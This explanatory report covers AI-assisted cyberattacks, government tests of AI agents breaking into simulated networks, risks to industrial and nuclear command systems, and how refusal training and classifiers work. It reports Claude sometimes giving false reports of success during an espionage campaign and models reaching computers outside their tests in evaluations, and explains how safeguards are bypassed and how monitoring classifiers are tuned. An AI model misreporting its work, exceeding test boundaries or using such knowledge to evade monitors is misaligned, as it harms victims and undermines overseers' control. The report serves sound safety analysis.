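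Most cyberattacks go through the same broad phases. The attacker learns about the target, gets into one computer, extends control across the network, and then carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing files or locking them for ransom.

A chatbot can advise an attacker in every phase, but he still has to understand the advice, act on it and describe what happened. An agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next one itself, while the attacker may do little more than pick the target and look through the stolen files. He therefore needs less skill and can attack many victims at once.

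Long attacks are hard for agents because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets only one try at each:

95% success per step: 0.95³² ≈ 19% for the whole attack

99% success per step: 0.99³² ≈ 72% for the whole attack

These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can often try again when they fail. But they show how a modest gain in reliability can let an agent that succeeded occasionally succeed regularly.

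### The evidence up to early 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the work, although Claude's reports of success were sometimes false.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this group with other people Anthropic has banned. The spies used about as many different methods as dozens of users Anthropic rated medium risk. They stood out because they had set Claude up to carry out one phase of the attack after another and decide for itself what to do next.

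Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most attackers used AI to prepare, and either carried out the later stages of an attack themselves or never reached them.

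The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, though some of that rise may come from better detection. The accounts are not a random sample, because the researchers chose those with enough detail to analyse. The company's risk score measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not how much damage it did.

These findings fit the International AI Safety Report's judgement in February 2026 that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without humans, though that judgement was becoming out of date by April.

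### Claude Mythos and the government tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

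Anthropic gave access to its model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. If so, Mythos was less unusual than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but two companies then had models with these abilities.

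Outside tests suggest the abilities were real. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models could take over a simulated office network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The model started with access to the network, and no defenders were trying to stop it, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

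The institute then built a harder test, a network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run.

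| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Weakly defended office | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Weakly defended office | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Weakly defended office | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened company network | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened company network | 11 of 11 completed runs |
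| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened company network | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is much stronger evidence than the four successes in the Government Accountability Office's test of attack plans. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in 20.

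The result still doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a user of the public version would have to get past. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

But AI agents have also got into real systems. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached computers outside the tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed. Real networks may have defenders, but they also contain careless mistakes that a test network built by experts may not.

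### What attackers have done with AI in 2026

The first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a zero-day flaw came to light in the spring. They planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google found out and worked with the software's maker to repair the flaw first. In June Sandra Joyce, a Google vice-president, told Congress that this was the only confirmed case the company had seen, though she expected that attackers were already using other such attacks. She also warned that attackers did not need the most advanced models, because they could get similar results by building the right software around weaker ones (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

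In September, Anthropic described more cases, including a Russian-speaking operation that it links to state espionage. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. The operators used AI in every phase and stepped in mainly to adjust its instructions. AI also helped them recover quickly when security products detected them, which used to take attackers a long time.

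Criminals worked in much the same way. Anthropic reports that suspected members of an extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, they started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

None of these attackers used Fable or Mythos either, so restricting the newest model does little to prevent attacks that older models already make easier. These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

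The best evidence on frequency comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers used no new weaknesses, the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Total attacks may have risen by less, since some attackers may have switched to AI for work they already did by hand.

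### Why an office network is not a power station

A power company uses office computers for email, bills and staff records, and different equipment, called *operational technology*, to open valves, run pumps and switch circuits. Much of this equipment consists of *programmable logic controllers*, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery. In a well-designed plant, barriers separate operational technology from the office network, so an attacker who controls every office computer may still be unable to operate the machinery.

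An attacker who reaches a plant's control system still has to understand that particular plant. A wrong command may only stop a machine, and causing lasting damage usually requires knowing what the machine does and which limits protect it. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature gets too high. If the computers fail, staff may be able to run the plant by hand.

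The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 shows both the barriers to such attacks and how attackers can get past them. The hackers had entered the power companies' office networks months earlier and needed that time to reach the controls. They cut power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

These protections can fail. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, although the intrusion was discovered when the system shut the plant down. Manual operation also has limits. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

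An attacker can also disrupt a physical service without controlling it. In 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution, and drivers emptied filling stations. A hospital that loses its patient records and appointment systems may have to turn ambulances away. The separation between office computers and plant controls therefore makes an explosion or a long blackout harder to cause, but does much less to prevent ordinary disruption.

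### AI against industrial equipment

The most detailed real case is an attack in January 2026 on a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an unknown attacker who used Claude to explore the utility's office network. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude found a server connected to it, identified the server as important and looked for a way in. The login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

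Dragos concludes that the AI models of the time gave attackers no new abilities against industrial systems, but made those systems easier to notice. That still helps attackers, because a thief who breaks into an office network for customer records may not realise that one of its servers connects to the pumps, and an AI agent can find that connection within hours.

Some plants connect their controllers directly to the internet, so attackers can reach them without going through the office network. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were searching for exposed Siemens controllers and using AI-generated programs against them. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies called this "an active threat" but described the activity as reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, neither of which means that the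 hackers had taken control of a plant.

In one of Anthropic's September cases, extortionists who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric cars in customers' homes. They had good reason to exaggerate, since they wanted a ransom. If the claim was true, they had some physical control, though much less than control of a power station.

Tests suggest that models are improving at this work. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In April, Mythos Preview failed the AI Security Institute's test on a simulated industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber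 capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated site had no active defenders.

No public case appears to show AI helping someone cause a blackout or poison a water supply. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Determined attackers also have options that don't involve hacking, such as the plans in the Government Accountability Office's test to attack substations with firearms or a drone.

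### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers point out that a software maker can use it to search its own code before anyone else sees it, and that one repair can protect millions of customers. Recent repairs support this view. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, repaired more than a thousand in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

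Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders will. An attack has a clear test of success, whether it gets in, and an agent can keep trying until it does. Defence often has no such test. An agent that installs a faulty repair or blocks the wrong connection can also shut down the business it is meant to protect, so a person has to check its work. He concludes that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can.

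Both arguments are sound, and the outcome depends on how quickly people install repairs. Take a program with 1,000 dangerous flaws, and suppose that attackers without AI would find and use 1% of them, or 10. With AI, they find 30% of any that remain, while the software's maker uses AI to repair most of them:

95% repaired: 50 remain, and attackers use 15

98% repaired: 20 remain, and attackers use 6

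no repairs installed: 1,000 remain, and attackers use 300

The figures are invented, but they show how the same technology can make a careful customer safer and a careless one much less safe. Delay in installing a repair is especially dangerous because attackers can learn from the published repair where the flaw was. Joyce reports that attackers already use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before victims have installed the repair.

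Industrial equipment is harder to update than a web browser, which can update itself overnight. A water company may have to stop its pumps to update a controller, and some controllers are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes. Defenders of industrial sites therefore gain least from AI that finds flaws, and depend more on keeping old equipment off the internet and being able to run it by hand.

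Restricted releases such as the one for Mythos give defenders time, but not much. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it tested, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had previously been six to ten months. Software companies can fix a lot in half a year, but many utilities would need longer just to plan and pay for new controllers.

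## Attacks on nuclear command systems

Nuclear forces, like many utilities, depend on old equipment that takes decades to replace, but governments guard it far more closely than water companies guard theirs. Warnings that AI could let someone "hack nuclear command" refer to several different attacks, from forging a launch order to misleading a president with a false report. Each would require different access and face different obstacles.

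### Always and never

In the US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile. Staff assess whether an attack is under way and bring the president and senior advisers together to confer. Communications links carry any order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems, including aircraft that could take over if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground.

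Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe two demands on nuclear command systems, known as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. The two demands conflict. An extra lock, for example, makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it could jam when a real order arrives.

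The American system was built piecemeal over decades and last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries launch orders. Such equipment is hard to maintain but also hard for an intruder to reach from the internet. Its replacements will be faster and more connected. Cortino and Murphy warn that the newer communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that the military may not have tested for every wartime condition.

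"Hacking nuclear command" can mean any of four things:

- An intruder issues a launch order.
- An intruder disables or corrupts the systems for warning and communication.
- Forged evidence misleads the people who decide.
- AI that a government builds into the system brings new weaknesses.

No successful cyberattack on a nuclear command system is publicly known. This is somewhat reassuring, since capable intelligence agencies have had decades to try, but both the intruder and the targeted government would have good reason to keep a successful attack secret. The closest public cases involve office networks. In 2020, hackers whom Washington linked to Russian intelligence got into business networks at the National Nuclear Security Administration, but the Energy Department said they had not affected its essential national security work.

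Most public information is about the United States. The other eight nuclear-armed states publish much less, so the safeguards described here may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

### An intruder issues a launch order

An intruder trying to launch a nuclear weapon would have to convince its crew that a message came from the president. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) explains that commanders send the president's decision as an authenticated "emergency action message". The crew checks the message against codes, so breaking into the network that carries it would not be enough. At least two people must then act together to launch the weapon. Skill at finding software flaws would not by itself give an AI model the codes, and the model could not turn the crew's keys.

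Today's nuclear weapons are themselves so old that they generally contain little information technology at risk, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, which covers a review by the US Government Accountability Office. Weapons that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes another protection, which it calls containment. Nuclear states try to limit how much of their force an intruder could reach from any one compromised point, and to avoid a flaw that all parts share.

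Outsiders can list these barriers but cannot tell how independent they are. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each of two barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting past both is one in a million. If the same hidden flaw defeats both, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. To prove which is true, a government would have to reveal how the system works, which could help an attacker.

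On the public evidence, a forged launch order is the least plausible of the four claims. However, authentication only establishes that an order is genuine. In the United States, the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the codes do not stop a president who has been misled. Torges notes that leaders often resist safeguards on their own orders because these limit their power.

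### An intruder disables warning or communications

An attacker could disrupt the system without launch codes, but would have to reach enough of it at the right moment. The military has built in many alternatives, so orders can travel by phone line, undersea cable, satellite or aircraft. To confirm a warning, the United States looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. To fake an attack, an intruder would have to make both show the same missiles in the same places.

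Nuclear command equipment has failed without any intruder. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, and the Air Force blamed a hardware fault. Officials said they could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. A single failure can cut normal contact with a large part of the force, but backups like this keep it from disabling the whole force.

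The greater danger may be how the other side interprets an intrusion. A country planning a nuclear first strike would want to blind its enemy beforehand, so even a failed attack on warning systems could look like the start of a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials regard an attack on NC3 as highly escalatory. Some warning radars also serve ordinary missile defence, so an enemy might attack them in a conventional war without any nuclear purpose. Cortino and Murphy write that AI-enabled attacks could harass parts of the system and leave false clues about who was responsible.

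AI is more likely to help with this kind of attack than with a forged order, because the attacker can do damage without controlling anything. Models have also taken over a hardened test network, which shows that agents can carry out long intrusions, though no one was guarding that network the way staff would guard a military one.

US law requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 could withstand cyberattack. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a further audit in January, on whether the Pentagon is effectively reducing cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems. The audit is not evidence that these systems are vulnerable. The most important findings will probably stay secret, so outsiders will not know how well the systems do in these inspections.

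### Forged evidence misleads the people who decide

A forger who can persuade the people who hold nuclear launch codes does not need to defeat the codes. The forgery has to reach someone with authority, look convincing, and lead to action before anyone disproves it. A deepfake of a foreign leader could not imitate a missile attack on its own, because it would not appear on radar, but it could make an ambiguous signal look more threatening, especially during a crisis.

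Time is the main constraint on checking whether a warning of attack is real. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, and after detection and assessment, a president might have only a few of those minutes to decide.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him. But when officers contacted the satellite and radar operators, none of them could see any missiles, and the alarm was over within minutes. Data from a realistic simulation of an attack had got into the live warning system.

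The false data was convincing because its makers had designed it to look like a real attack. Officers caught the error because they could get evidence from sources that the test data had not contaminated. They also had reason to doubt the warning, since nothing in world politics that morning suggested that the Soviet Union was about to strike. During a crisis, the same data might have seemed to confirm fears of an attack.

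A more recent error involved AI. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous sources.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, checked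 work.

Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, officials looked into the report's origins only just before the planned operation, then called it off. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

This was an error, not misuse. In CNN's account, no one set out to deceive the military, and no intruder was involved. The incident is still the best public evidence that false information could mislead commanders, because a forger would also want a false claim, in a form its readers trust, to move forces before anyone checks where it came from.

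The comparison with nuclear command is limited. The planned operation was a boarding, and nothing in the published accounts involves nuclear forces or the missile warning system. The military also had more time to check the intelligence than it would have during a missile attack, though it checked late. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's real cargo or destination. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

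In 1979 the officers could compare the screens with the sensors behind them, but a reader of the ship report was given a finished conclusion. He needed to know that a chatbot had produced it before he could tell what to check. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output.

### AI inside the system

Governments could also create the weakness themselves by giving AI a role in warning or decisions. This would matter only if they relied on the AI for a task where a mistake could spread, and the people working with it missed the mistake.

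The United States seems to be adopting AI slowly in nuclear operations and quickly elsewhere in the military. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they write that this use of AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They do see progress on using AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where it could make systems harder to break into.

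The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is less reassured by that division. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, 2026) argues that intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support already shape how leaders interpret a warning. A president may make the final decision but still depend on assessments that AI wrote, or have too little time to decide without them. The ship incident supports NTI's argument, because the AI had no connection to a weapon and people made every decision.

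AI could also prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other tools could detect faulty sensors. Agahi worries that software may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to determine whether it is a threat.

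Some arithmetic shows why fewer false alarms would be a real gain without making any single alarm trustworthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning program examines 1,000 harmless signals a year and mistakes 0.1% of them for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 200 years and the program always detects it. A better program cuts the error rate to 0.01%:

error rate 0.1%: 200 false alarms and 1 real one in 200 years, so 99.5% of alarms are false

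error rate 0.01%: 20 false alarms and 1 real one in 200 years, so 95% of alarms are false

Operators might come to trust the better program because it would make a mistake only once a decade, but any attack it reported would still almost certainly be a false alarm. Developers also have to train such a program on tests and simulations, because no data exists from a real nuclear missile attack.

A government might go further and automate the launch itself. The Soviet Union built a partial version, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, who would still have to order the launch.

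In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) fear that a state could use automation to threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of the country that made it. A machine that launches automatically when an opponent crosses a line gives the leader who made the threat no chance to back down. In a survey experiment, they asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that helped it. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

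The result identifies an incentive to automate other than speed or efficiency. A state that acted on this incentive would also remove the people who might question false data, as the officers did in 1979. The evidence is limited, because the survey respondents were not leaders in a war and the scenario did not require Russia to prove that its machine was real and that nobody could switch it off.

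### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, as Cortino and Murphy recount. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This commitment is broader than the joint statement because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

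Wider agreement has been harder to get. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, calls for human control and oversight of those systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

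A country can vote against the resolution without supporting machines that launch missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider objection to international control of AI, which US delegates raised against a separate resolution on military uses of AI. Still, the countries whose behaviour the resolution was meant to change declined to support it, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind them.

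The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel works, a government that receives an alarming recording could ask the other side whether it is forged.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving advanced AI, and that it should not act autonomously in major operations (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This appears to go beyond the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,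 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

Even a detailed promise would be hard to check. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific* says that strategic arms control agreements leave out NC3 because these systems are too opaque for anyone to verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily tell whether software summarised the evidence a general showed his president.

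Cortino and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. They see some common ground in the concerns those states have expressed at the United Nations. They also want the United States to examine whether its rules and procedures can cope with fast, ambiguous events, because replacing old equipment will not be enough.

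NTI's preferred remedy is the *fail-safe review*, which a country can carry out without having to trust another. It is a regular, independent examination of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress ordered a US review in a law for the 2022 financial year. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI, because older reviews assumed that engineers could test a system fully and that it would then behave largely as designed.

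### When a tiny probability matters

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the ship incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". Several things would have had to happen first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boarding had gone ahead, and that there was a 10% chance of an armed clash, a 5% chance that a clash became a war, and a 5% chance that the war became nuclear:

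10% × 5% × 5% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

So nuclear war would have been very unlikely, and human extinction even less likely. But if such a war killed 100 million people, a 1 in 4,000 chance of it would mean 25,000 expected deaths. Few people would knowingly accept that risk in exchange for an unchecked chatbot answer. When the harm is this large, a low probability doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Nor does the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, because we would expect the same record if the yearly chance were small but real.

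The same reasoning is easy to abuse because the result depends on guesses that nobody can test. If each of the three percentages could be three times too high or too low, the average could be anywhere from about 900 to 675,000 deaths. Someone who wants to win an argument can pick the higher figures, or invent a scenario and multiply a made-up probability by the world's population. Used this way, the calculation makes every imaginable disaster look urgent and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

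Multiplying a small probability by a very large harm can also justify dangerous precautions. Schwartz and Horowitz mention two American writers who want the United States to build its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack. A supporter could multiply the small chance that a surprise attack kills the leadership by the harm of the country's destruction, and conclude that automatic retaliation is worth almost any sacrifice. That calculation leaves out the chance that the machine responds to a false alarm.

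A better way to judge a precaution is by how much it would reduce the risk and what new risks it would create. Fail-safe reviews do well on this test because they do not make a launch faster or easier. They are also cheap compared with the $154 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend on NC3 from 2025 to 2034. A hypothetical $100 million review would add less than 0.1% to that total.

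## Refusal training and filters: a model that declines still knows

Fail-safe reviews protect the systems an attacker wants to reach. AI companies try to stop him earlier, when he asks a model for help. Most of their safeguards change the answers he gets without changing the information stored in the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, did not have the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, while Mythos had the strongest cyber abilities of any model at the time.

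OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar gap for that newer model. When asked for a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under its normal safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

A model is *unable* to do something if no request or setting gets it to do it. It is *unwilling* if it has the ability but training or filters block the answer, though the word doesn't imply that a model has wishes. A refusal looks the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to test it with the safeguards off.

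### How refusal training works

A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a text about poisons as readily as one about gardening, because it learned to predict both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the usual ways to change this.

The developer first collects example requests and writes the answer it wants for each. Some answers are refusals, and others are helpful replies to harmless questions that sound similar, such as which cleaning products are unsafe to store together. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make these answers more probable.

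Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the better one. Another AI model can also make the choice by following written principles. From many such choices the developer trains a scoring model, which gives every answer a number. In a common version, the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

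If a polite refusal scores 3 and instructions for a poison score 1, the gap is 2, and the formula gives about an 88% chance that people will prefer the refusal. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers cannot write an example for every dangerous request, so refusal training relies on generalisation. The model learns a pattern that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and this pattern usually sorts new requests correctly too. But it may not quite match the distinction the developer intended, so an unforeseen wording or setting can lead the model to refuse a novelist's harmless question or help someone plan a poisoning. Testers keep finding ways past such training, including in the newest models.

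Refusal training leaves knowledge in place because the scoring model evaluates only answers. A model that contains the instructions but declines to give them gets the same score as one that never had them, so the training doesn't reward removing the knowledge.

There is good evidence that the knowledge survives refusal training. When the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got past models' safeguards, the answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A little further training can also bring the answers back. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* mentions a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. Nobody could restore that much knowledge so cheaply if the safety training had destroyed it.

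### What better refusals achieve

Refusal training has nonetheless improved a lot. OpenAI tested its models on *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get past the safeguards. The table shows the share each model refused without an outside filter.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattack | 59.0% | 91.5% |

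The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had other AI models write these requests specifically to defeat its earlier models. Astra's high scores still show that it had learned more than a list of known tricks, because half of the requests came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training.

A refusal rate of 98% is also less protective than it sounds if someone can keep trying. Suppose every new attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance of getting through:

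chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds = 1 − 0.982⁴⁰ ≈ 52%

Real attempts are not independent, since a person who fails ten times may have run out of ideas or learned something. One harmful answer is also rarely enough for an attack. But the calculation shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

Stricter refusals also block more harmless requests. On OpenAI's tests of ordinary biology requests, Astra gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of the severe ones, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless ones, twice as many as before.

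### The layers around a model

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five practices that frontier developers now use. Developers filter training data, train the resulting model to behave safely, monitor how people use it, and control who gets access. They also evaluate the model before release to help decide whether to release it, on what conditions and with which safeguards. Only data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning something in the first place.

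Much of the monitoring depends on classifiers. They are useful partly because developers train them separately from the main model, so a wording that gets past the model's refusals may not get past the classifier.

OpenAI screens conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two stages. A fast classifier first flags those on a sensitive topic. A slower model then assesses what the answer would allow someone to do, and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the numbers inside the main model as it produces an answer. If those numbers resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether it can continue.

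When Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 flag a request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of simply blocking it, and notify the user. A student whose innocent question is flagged still gets a decent answer, which makes it easier for the company to set the classifiers cautiously. At launch, they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### Why most alarms are false

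As with deepfake detectors on a large platform, even an excellent classifier mostly raises false alarms, because so few users are malicious. Take an invented service with 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms: 100 × 95% = 95

false alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

misses: 5

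Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm took three minutes to check, the company would need more than 600 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a conversation counts as suspicious. Moving it exchanges one kind of error for the other. In the same invented service, three settings might look like this:

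| Threshold | Malicious caught | Malicious missed | Innocent flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 100,000 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 10,000 |

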